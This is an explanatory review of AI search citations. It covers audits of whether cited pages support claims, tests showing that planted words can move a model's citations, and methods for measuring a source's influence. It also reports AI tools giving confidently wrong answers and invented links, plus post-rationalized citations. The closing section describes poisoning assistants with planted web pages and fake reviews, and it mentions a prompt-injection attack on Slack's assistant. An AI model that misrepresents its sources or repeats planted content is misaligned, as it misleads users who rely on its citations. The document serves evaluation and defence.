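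The benefit may also be smaller in everyday use. Participants saw some answers with sources and some without, and 29 of them wrote that they had rejected answers because the sources were missing. When every answer comes with links, readers can't use missing sources to decide which answers to reject. They also click on links much less often than participants did.

### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone

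Most readers may not need to check citations themselves, because they can benefit when others do. If one reader in a hundred opens a source, finds an error and reports it, the company can fix the answer for the other 99.

This can work for popular answers. Suppose 10,000 people see the same wrong answer and 1% of them open a source. If a third of those 100 people notice the error and a tenth of those who notice report it, the company gets about three reports. But if only 50 people see the answer, the chance of even one report is less than 2%. The rates for noticing and reporting are made up, since none of these studies measured reporting, but with other rates, popular answers would still get more reports than obscure ones.

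The reply also depends on everyone seeing the same answer. A mistake in an encyclopedia stays on the page until someone corrects it, while an AI assistant may write a new answer each time someone asks. Pew Research Center notes that Google's summary for a given search can change over time, and Kim and colleagues note that a language model can respond differently to identical questions. One reader may therefore report an error that the next reader never sees, or check a correct answer while someone else gets a wrong one. A report helps other people most when it leads the company to fix the cause, such as an unreliable website that keeps turning up in the assistant's searches.

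Professional checkers can avoid some of these problems. Researchers and journalists can collect thousands of answers, including answers to obscure questions, and compare each statement with the page it cites. Citations make this work far easier. The work benefits even people who never click on a citation, because it can show how often a product's citations support its statements and can put pressure on the company to improve them. However, readers still can't tell from it whether the citations in a particular answer support what the answer says.

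## Whether the cited page supports the claim

Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of AI citations with the pages they link to, and their results differ widely, even for the same product. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11% of the claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 43% of the cited statements in the same kind of summary lacked support. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each team counted.

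### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. They defined citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support.

The table scores a made-up answer of four sentences.

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
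|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and is about 1.7 miles long. | A and B | A gives the year, B gives the length | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Its color is called International Orange. | C | The name of the color | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It cost about $35 million to build. | D | The bridge's tolls, but not its cost | No | 0 of 1 |
| It connects San Francisco with Marin County. | None | | No | |

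Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Pages A and B each support only half of the first sentence, but both count because together they support all of it.

The last sentence lowers recall even though few people would doubt it. Liu and colleagues expect a source for every statement about the world, since a fact obvious to one reader may be new to another.

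Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. If an answer cites a supporting page after every sentence, but buries it among many irrelevant ones, it has high recall and low precision. An answer with one good citation and ten uncited sentences has perfect precision but low recall.

The scores don't measure whether an answer is true. All four sentences about the bridge are true despite the low scores, and an answer can score high by repeating an error from a page it cites.

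### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

A page can fully support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking why they should avoid exercise after donating blood. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, cited a fitness app's blog for a warning about dizziness, fatigue and bleeding, and the warning matched the blog almost word for word.

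Seo and colleagues gave this citation the highest score for fidelity (whether the page supports the claim) and the lowest for source suitability (whether that kind of page is credible enough for the question). The warning may well be correct, but a reader who opened the link would learn only that a fitness company had published the same sentence.

In another of their examples, GPT-5 cited an archived page from the CDC, the US public health agency, for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The citation got the highest score for suitability but the lowest for fidelity, because the figure isn't on the page. But the figure can be calculated from the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. A citation can therefore fail a support check even when the claim is a reasonable inference from the cited page.

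Seo and colleagues score suitability using a grid of ten subjects and six kinds of publisher. A forum post gets the highest score for programming, where forums are often the best source, and the lowest for medicine. The score depends on the kind of page, not its content, so a careful blog post by a doctor would score no better than the fitness app's. The score also can't show whether someone planted the page to mislead assistants.

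### The 2023 audit

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four commercial AI search products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Thirty-four trained people compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision), and citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall).

Products varied widely around these averages. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, and YouChat the lowest, at 63.6%. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, compared with 68.7% for Perplexity.

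The people checking the answers also rated how helpful and informative they were. YouChat got the highest rating (4.62 out of 5) and Bing Chat the lowest (4.34), the reverse of their order on precision. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation appears to rest on four data points, because the averages for the four products give the same figure. It shows that products rated more useful tended to cite less precisely, but not that the more useful answers from any one product tend to have worse citations.

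Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. A page almost always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were precise but its answer was not very useful.

Liu and colleagues left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither put citations within its answers, but such citations are now standard. AI models also now do most of the grading, which lets researchers check far more citations than people could. The newer audits use different questions, graders and definitions, so they can't show whether citations have become more accurate since 2023.

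### A larger test of ten models

Seo and colleagues built a much larger dataset, CiteTrace. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities, including ones on medicine, law, cooking and programming, where answers require expertise and companies have a commercial interest in influencing them. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They graded 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a passage from an answer and a page it cited.

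The table shows how they scored fidelity.

| Score | Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% |
| 4 | Amplified | The answer overstates what is on the page, for example by dropping a "may" | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page contains the opposite conclusion | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related material but doesn't back the claim | 6.1% |
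| 1 | Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

Citations scored 1 or 2 count as failures, which gives a failure rate of 30.6%. In most of these citations, the claim is missing from the page, though Seo and colleagues describe them as distorting their sources. Overstated and contradicted claims, the clearest distortions, don't count as failures. Counting every citation short of full support as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

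Citations failed on suitability 27.1% of the time. The rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law or finance and 21.1% for other subjects. A third score measured whether the page's purpose suited the question, which a sales page cited for a factual question would not. Only 5.1% of citations failed on this score.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did all the grading. To test it, three people independently labeled 200 examples for each type of judgment. On fidelity, its agreement with the majority label was 0.858 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three people agreed with one another about as closely.

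Even a good grader's accuracy depends on getting the right text, and the five companies' systems differ in this respect. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker. These can include a sentence the citation wasn't meant to support, which would make these companies' citations look worse than they are.

For Anthropic, the study treated the "cited_text" field as part of the answer, but that field holds a passage quoted from the source. If the study graded that passage, it was largely comparing the source with itself, which would make Claude's citations look better than they are. The near-identical wording in the blood donation example would fit this explanation.

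### Whether models must choose between support and suitability

Seo and colleagues report that models with good fidelity tended to have poor suitability, and the reverse. The table gives each company's failure rates.

| Company | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

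Part of the difference comes from the sources the models use. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official bodies and 5% from blogs and social media, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 12% and 34.5%.

But the evidence for the trade-off depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, which are at opposite ends of the table. Google's suitability rate was almost the same as Anthropic's, yet its fidelity failures were more than twice as common. Some of the spread in fidelity could also come from differences in how the researchers extracted the text.

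Perplexity's results also suggest that a company can improve fidelity without making suitability much worse. Its reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its standard model. Its suitability failure rate was only slightly higher, at 31.5% compared with 30.0%.

### The pages nobody could grade

The researchers needed a page's text to grade a citation, and their software failed to retrieve it for 36.8% of citations. They also dropped citations with unusable text and graded the rest, about 60% of the original 1.27 million.

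Forums, blogs and social media sites were especially likely to block the software, so their pages were more often missing. Since these often count as unsuitable sources, Seo and colleagues describe the failure rates they report as lower bounds. But they also report that the software often failed on PDFs, many of which were research papers and official documents. Leaving those out makes the sources look less suitable than they were.

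The 30.6% failure rate for fidelity covers only the citations that the researchers could grade, and there is no way to tell whether including the missing pages would raise or lower it. The overall rate would be about 18% if every ungraded citation supported its statement and about 58% if none did.

### How errors add up within an answer

*Verified Misguidance* says in one place that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, and in others that up to 90% do. Its results support 96%, but as a share of answers, not users. That figure comes from one model, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which had at least one failed citation in 96.1% of its answers. The lowest rate was 71.3%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the average across the ten models was about 88%. An answer counts toward these rates if any of its citations fails on any of the three scores, so one unsuitable blog among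 ten good sources is enough.

These rates are so high because most answers have several citations, and each is another chance for something to go wrong. If each citation has a probability *p* of failing, and failures are independent of one another, the chance that an answer with *n* citations contains at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With the overall fidelity failure rate of 0.306 and seven citations, that gives 1 − 0.694^7, or about 92%.

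It isn't realistic to treat citations as independent, because when one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. If the search finds no good pages for an obscure question, most of the citations may fail, while on an easy question they may all be fine.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a fidelity failure rate of 30.0% and averaged 7.2 gradable citations per answer. The formula predicts that about 92% of its answers would contain at least one failure, but only 64.8% did. Some of the gap arises because the number of citations varies from answer to answer, but failures also seem to cluster in the same answers. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has some reason to be more suspicious of the others in that answer.

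### Why two audits of Google's summaries disagree

Xu and colleagues searched Google for trending topics in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews. An AI model split these into 98,020 short claims and compared each with the cited pages. It classified 7.0% of the claims as missing from every page, 2.7% as contradicting a page, and 1.4% as involving a point on which the pages disagreed. One Overview, for example, stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described the mission as looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

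The resulting rate, 11% of claims, is much lower than CiteTrace's. The main reason is probably that Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages an Overview cited, typically about eight. A claim passed if any of them supported it, even if the link next to the claim led to the wrong page. CiteTrace graded each citation separately. The questions also differed, with more than half of these Overviews covering sports or entertainment.

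The 11% also includes some false alarms. The researchers often retrieved weather pages after the forecasts had changed, and they did not retrieve social media pages. If those social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The rate of unsupported material also depends on whether one counts claims or whole summaries. Only 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check contained at least one such claim. This difference helps explain an apparently far worse result from Oumi, an AI company that tested Google's summaries for the New York Times. Oumi used 4,326 searches from a set of factual questions, according to Search Engine Land. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 56% of the summaries that answered correctly in February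 2026 had links that did not fully support them. Both tests suggest that more than half of these summaries contain something their links don't support.

Oumi also found that accuracy can improve while support gets worse. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of summaries that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct summaries not fully supported by their cited pages also rose, from 37% to 56%.

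The findings on health are the hardest to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues, who collected Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026, estimated support for only 56.7% of cited statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

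Several differences could explain the gap. Xu and colleagues studied only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a test of medical AI, which averaged 44 words and often required detailed clinical knowledge. They also compared each statement only with the pages cited for it.

Their grading software was also stricter than people, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements when people accepted 67%. The 56.7% estimate corrects for this, but the correction leaves a wide range of uncertainty, from 45% to 69%. Even the top of that range is far below 94.8%, so the choice of questions and the method of comparison probably explain more of the gap than the grader does.

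Using grading criteria written by doctors, Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well an Overview was supported and how good its answer was. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the uncited Overviews tended to answer longer and riskier questions, but it provides no evidence that health answers with links are more often right.

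### Finding the original source

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a different kind of test. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, since pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article in the first three results.

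The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Some invented links. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

An error rate from this test would not be comparable with the others, because the tools had to identify one particular page. Some linked to a copy of the article on another site. A copy would pass a support check because it contains the same words, but it doesn't correctly identify the original publisher. The test is a better guide to how assistants credit journalists than to how often cited pages support their everyday answers.

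### Whether users prefer accurate citations

Companies would have a strong reason to fix bad citations if users noticed them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes from people who compared two AI answers and picked the one they preferred. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, and this preference was almost as strongly associated with irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27, where zero would mean no relationship) as with supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect.

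These are correlations, so something else about the answers with more citations may have appealed to people. But the result fits Li and Aral's experiment, in which replacing a good link with a bad one barely changed people's trust.

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the number of citations no longer had a significant effect on which answer people chose when both answers cited at least one news source. People also showed no significant preference for higher-quality news sources. The length of the answer still predicted their choice.

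People can be more discerning in some settings. *SciArena* (2025) collected similar votes on questions about scientific literature and found that supporting citations made an answer more popular, while irrelevant ones made it less popular. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that these voters preferred fewer but more diverse citations. They may have paid more attention to citations than people usually do because citations are central to this kind of question.

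Training an assistant on votes like those in *Search Arena* would reward it for adding links, with almost no extra reward for links that support the text. Training on votes like those in *SciArena* would penalize it for irrelevant links.

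## Whether the cited page shaped the answer

To find out whether a model used the page it cites, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by adding words to a page, removing pages, or tracing the calculations that produce a citation. Comparing the answer with the cited page can't show this.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

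1. The system retrieved the page for this question.
2. The page supports the statement.
3. The page had a causal effect on the statement.

Audits of AI search products test the second condition but not the third. In these audits, the second condition fails for 10% to 40% of claims.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites Document 1.

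If the model took the answer from Document 1, the citation is faithful. But the model may have learned the answer in training and then cited Document 1 because it matched that answer. This is called post-rationalization, and it makes the citation correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases. The model could also post-rationalize badly by citing Document 2, which contains the word "Berlin" but nothing about capitals, though a support check would catch that mistake.

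Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is abstract, so they suggest two tests that a faithful citation should pass. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited page, the model should change its answer or draw on something else. This is hard to test from outside, because a model that answers from memory may write the same sentence as before. Second, if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

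### Influence without a citation

A page can influence an answer whether or not the model cites it, which gives four possibilities.

| | Influenced the answer | Did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | The link leads to a page that helped produce the answer | The link is an afterthought, though the page may still support the statement |
| **Not cited** | The reader has no sign that the page mattered | Usually harmless, unless the page held evidence that the answer should have used |

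Post-rationalized citations belong in the top right cell, which has received the most attention. The bottom left cell matters more for manipulated answers, because readers can open and judge a bad page that is cited but not one they never learn about. In a demonstrated attack on the AI assistant of Slack, a workplace chat service, the answer didn't cite the message that steered it.

A page can also influence an answer that doesn't agree with it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how seven models decided requests under written rules when they also saw similar past cases. Four tended to follow the outcomes recorded for those cases, and DeepSeek did so even when told not to rely on the cases. The study found no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

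When the past cases had no recorded outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing cases whose facts called for denial. A page can apparently push a model away from the conclusion the page supports. A search for pages that agree with the answer would miss this influence.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that sorts pages into the four cells. It removes each retrieved page in turn and measures how much the answer and its citations change. In the paper's worked example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two pages that the question's creators had marked as evidence. Yet the system classed only one of those two pages as influential, along with seven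 of the eight uncited pages.

Much of this seemingly alarming result comes from the method. The cutoff for "influential" is normally the median score, so at least half the pages always pass. The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1, so even the two pages below the cutoff must have averaged more than 0.8. Removing any page changed most of the answer's wording or citations, possibly more because a small model rephrases itself easily than because each page shaped the answer.

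The model had 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), far fewer than the largest models have. Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence measurements for their full test of 7,405 questions because each question would have needed about 11 runs of the model. Their example shows that an answer can get a perfect score on a support check even when a source it doesn't cite influenced it, but not how often this happens.

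### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalization that involves planting a few words in a page. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a different model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and gave a real example, in which the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*.

1. The model received five passages and answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker. It cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger.
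2. The researchers copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the," and added them to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that never mentions Ledger. They left passage 1 in place and asked the question again.
3. They checked whether the citation had moved. It had: the model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary.

Passage 1 still contained the whole claim, while the four planted words ended before naming the role. If the model had chosen its citation by meaning, it would have kept citing Passage 1. Since adding four words can change which passage the model cites, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

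### Why one study found 57% and another 14%

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters. Both studies used Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The table shows how often each model cited the page containing the planted words.

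| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant page that the answer had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A page that the answer had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| An unrelated page | 12% | 10.8% |

The highest figure, 57%, comes from one 2024 model on one set of questions, in a test designed to lead it to cite the wrong page. It does not measure how many ordinary citations are afterthoughts, but it has since been cited as if it did. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, states that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized.

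Khan and Bhuyan also tested three other collections of questions. Planting words in a relevant but uncited page moved the citation in 9.1% of cases on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web text, while the others use Wikipedia, so its low rate may be the most relevant to AI search. But its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the web text or the answer length explains the low rate.

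The researchers added a control that measures how often the model would cite the page without the planted words. For relevant but uncited pages, this rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original passages and the model, set to always pick the most likely next word, repeats its original answer. The control therefore can't explain the drop from 57% to 14%.

The way researchers count citations matters more for pages that the answer had already cited for something else. If they count any citation of such a page, the rate is 79% to 90% after planting, but it is 100% without planting because they chose pages that the model had already cited. The 13.0% in the table counts only citations attached to the claim whose words the researchers had planted.

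Several other differences could explain the drop:

- Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to abandon the right page to cite the wrong one. Command R+ could cite several pages for one statement and may often have added the altered page while keeping the original.
- Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Had Wallat and colleagues done the same, their 57% could have been as low as 36% to 40%.
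- Wallat and colleagues planted the short phrases that Command R+ itself had marked as needing a citation, such as "Emperor penguin." Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters, which could be an awkward fragment.

The two models behaved much more alike when the planted words were in an unrelated page. One possible reason is that Command R+ predicts which documents are relevant, and which it should cite, before it writes anything. It would rarely select an unrelated page at that stage, while a small influence from the planted words might be enough for it to select a relevant one.

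### What the planting test can and can't show

The test shows that models choose some citations by matching words, but not how often they answer from memory. A model could write every answer from memory, cite the page closest to each answer in meaning, and still pass the test every time.

A model could also fail by following its instructions clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan told theirs to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain some of the claim's words. They acknowledge this possibility but did not check the cases by hand, so their statement that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful goes further than their evidence.

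Their comparison between models is more reliable. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. No agent followed them significantly less often than the original model on any of the four collections, and one followed them significantly more often on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

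One would expect this from the rewards, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong page loses no reward. The study would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training. One agent declined to answer as many as 52% of the questions in one collection.

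Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That might work, but the model could instead learn to ignore stray fragments without becoming any more likely to cite the pages it used.

### Measuring influence by removing a page

A more direct approach is to take a page away and see what happens. Researchers usually don't ask the model for a new answer. They calculate how likely it would have been to write the same statement without the page:

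influence of page *j* = log *p*(*s* | all pages) − log *p*(*s* | all pages except *j*)

Here *p*(*s* | all pages) is the probability that the model writes statement *s* when it has every page. A score of zero means that removing the page doesn't change the statement's probability, and a negative score means that the page makes the statement less likely. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that the page roughly doubles the probability.

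Suppose someone asks when a town library closes on Fridays. The model receives the library's own page and a local newsletter, which both give 6 p.m., and a page about the building's history. It answers "6 p.m." The numbers below are made up.

| Pages the model receives | Probability of "6 p.m." | Drop in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | |
| All but the library's page | 0.76 | 0.05 |
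| All but the newsletter | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| All but the history page | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Only the history page | 0.04 | 3.00 |

The model clearly got the time from the library's page, the newsletter, or both, since removing both makes the answer 20 times less likely. Removing any one page has little effect because the model can still get the time from at least one of those two.

Search results often overlap like this. Across 125 queries, *CITECHOICE* (2026) found at least 1,894 pairs of pages that appeared in the same search and supported at least one of the same points, not counting copies of the same text.

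In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) measured the effect of removing evidence on 51 questions for which the model had two pages of it. In 13.7% of cases, removing either page alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer wrong. For example, when asked to identify a book series, the model still named the right one without either page, but chose a different one without both. Jain and Vedam call such pages complementary, but the pages behave more like substitutes, since either one was enough.

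Their other results qualify the research on post-rationalization. Models may choose their citations carelessly, but their answers to hard questions do depend on what they retrieve. The questions required combining facts from several pages, and a small model, Qwen-3 8B, got 58% of them right with the retrieved pages but only 22% without any. Removing one key page cut the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, from 69% to 48%.

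### When the model already knows the answer

A model's memory can hide a page's influence, just as a duplicate page can. If the model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing Document 1 will barely change its answer. A score near zero could mean that the page was irrelevant, or that it was relevant but the model could have answered without it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether existing methods of measuring a passage's influence on an answer can show whether the model had already trained on that passage. They trained three models further on a set of cybersecurity texts. For each test question, they then supplied six passages, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the training. They adapted four methods to sort the passages into these two groups.

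All four methods did about as well as chance, and the best result was 52%. None was designed for this task, so adapting them better might improve the results. But the same fact can still be stored in the model after the page is removed from the context, so the basic difficulty would remain.

This shows that the third condition for a faithful citation is ambiguous. Removing the page tests whether the model would have written the statement without it. The model might have, even if it got the statement from the page this time. A low score is therefore weak evidence of post-rationalization, while a high score is good evidence that the page mattered. The problem is smaller for claims that first appeared after the model's training, including many planted ones, since the model can't have memorized them.

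### ContextCite and its successors

Removing pages one at a time takes one run of the model per page, and scoring individual sentences this way takes many more. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs fewer runs. It removes a random selection of sentences, records how likely the model still is to produce the original statement, and repeats this as few as 32 times. It then scores each sentence so that the scores of the remaining sentences add up to a good prediction of that likelihood. So few runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

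Random removal also helps with duplicates, because some runs leave out both copies of a fact. In the library example, averaging a page's effect over every combination of the other pages would raise the scores for the library's page and the newsletter from 0.05 and 0.03 to about 1.5 each.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the method on contexts containing injected instructions. It ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

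Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of single removals, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, though smaller models give less accurate scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts influence from attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. This takes less than half as long as running the model once.

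*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which estimates the effect of removing each word or word fragment, with a mathematical limit on the error. The number of runs needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the text. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many runs.

The guarantee holds only if the model's output changes smoothly enough as the method gradually mutes parts of the text. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this smoothness in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. But even a perfect estimate would have the usual weakness of single removals, and would still give the library's page a score of only 0.05.

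Readers generally can't use these methods on a commercial assistant because the methods require the full text that the model received, along with its probabilities or internal calculations. The company that runs the assistant has all of these, so it could measure influence and show the results, at some extra cost per answer.

### How a model decides to cite

Removal tests a model without examining its internals. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss instead looked for the internal parts that produce a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and inspect.

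The researchers asked the model each question, such as the capital of Uganda, twice: once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. They then copied pieces of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other. If copying a piece changed how likely the model was to begin a citation after its answer, that piece played some part in whether the model cited a source.

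Many parts of the model's computation affected whether it cited the document. Early on, the model matched the name "Uganda" in the question to the same name in the document, and later stages built on that match. The calculations at the point where the model wrote its answer, "Kampala," were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be central if the model cited the document because it had used it. They suggest that a separate process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites a document.

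They also strengthened the parts of the model they had identified in cases where it had failed to cite a relevant document. This restored more than 90% of the missing citations and had little effect on whether the answers were correct, which is further evidence that answering and citing are at least partly separate.

However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Their design also made name matching an easy shortcut, since apparently only the relevant document mentioned the country in the question. An irrelevant document about Uganda would have been a harder test of whether the model checks anything else. Still, relying on matching names would help explain why the words "Heath Ledger" could lead a model to cite a Batman cartoon.

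### Whether readers need to know where an answer came from

One could object that if the cited page supports a statement, the reader has a good reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. A journalist may also write down a date from memory and look up a source afterwards, and few readers would consider the article less reliable for it.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. In these terms, the objection is that readers need only corroboration.

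For simple facts, it doesn't matter whether the cited page shaped the answer. Someone who asks for the capital of Germany loses nothing if the model produced "Berlin" from its training data and then found a page that confirms it. This might even be better than copying the answer from the page, since the training data and the page could be two separate sources that agree.

But a source's agreement with the answer is much weaker evidence if the model chose the source because it agreed. Suppose a system retrieves five good studies of a sleep supplement, of which one finds that it works and four find that it doesn't. The model was trained on a lot of enthusiastic marketing, so it answers that the supplement works and cites the one favorable study. The citation would pass any support check, because the study does support the claim. But a reader who knew that the model had started with its conclusion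 would want to see the other four studies.

A list of every page the system retrieved would help here, even without any measure of influence. It would help less when the problem is a hidden interest. Suppose someone asks which of two water heaters to buy. A comparison page written by one manufacturer leads the model to recommend that company's heater, but the answer cites an independent laboratory for each heater's energy use. The energy figures are correct, but the reader may assume that the laboratory's tests led to the recommendation. Even if the manufacturer's page appears in a long list of retrieved pages, the reader can't tell that it determined the recommendation.

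The objection also depends on readers being able to tell whether a page supports a claim. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical assistant that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. A patient who can't follow the document has to assume that the model read it and applied it correctly. If the model chose the document because the drug names matched, that assumption is false. Wallat and colleagues make a similar point about legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and simple support checks may fail.

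This last case is less decisive than the other two. Most of all, the patient needs someone competent to compare the claim with the document, and a pharmacist could do that without knowing how the model works. Knowing what shaped the answer matters more when no such person is available, or when the answer is wrong and someone needs to find out why. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model misreads a page and writes something false, a search for supporting pages may find nothing, while a measure of influence can identify the passage it misread.

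Causal history can't replace a credible source, either. Even a citation of a planted page can meet all three conditions for faithfulness.

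## When the cited pages were planted to mislead

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours.

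A link to Germain's article would have been a faithful citation, leading readers to the true origin of a false answer.

A reader who opened that link would have found a man praising himself on his own website, which is a good reason for doubt. A more careful deceiver would hide that clue, as China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed in March 2026. At its request, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called Apollo 9, then used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to publish reviews from made-up customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and three days later several did, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

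The product's invented features included "quantum-entanglement sensors," according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Some users still got the recommendation the day after the broadcast, though most chatbots later noted that the product wasn't real.

### Where optimization becomes deception

Companies have an obvious interest in what AI assistants recommend, and many now pay for generative engine optimization, or GEO. This means writing or rewriting web pages so that assistants are more likely to use them. It covers at least three practices:

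- **Ordinary optimization** makes an honest page easier for an assistant to find and use, for example by stating a hotel's check-in times clearly.
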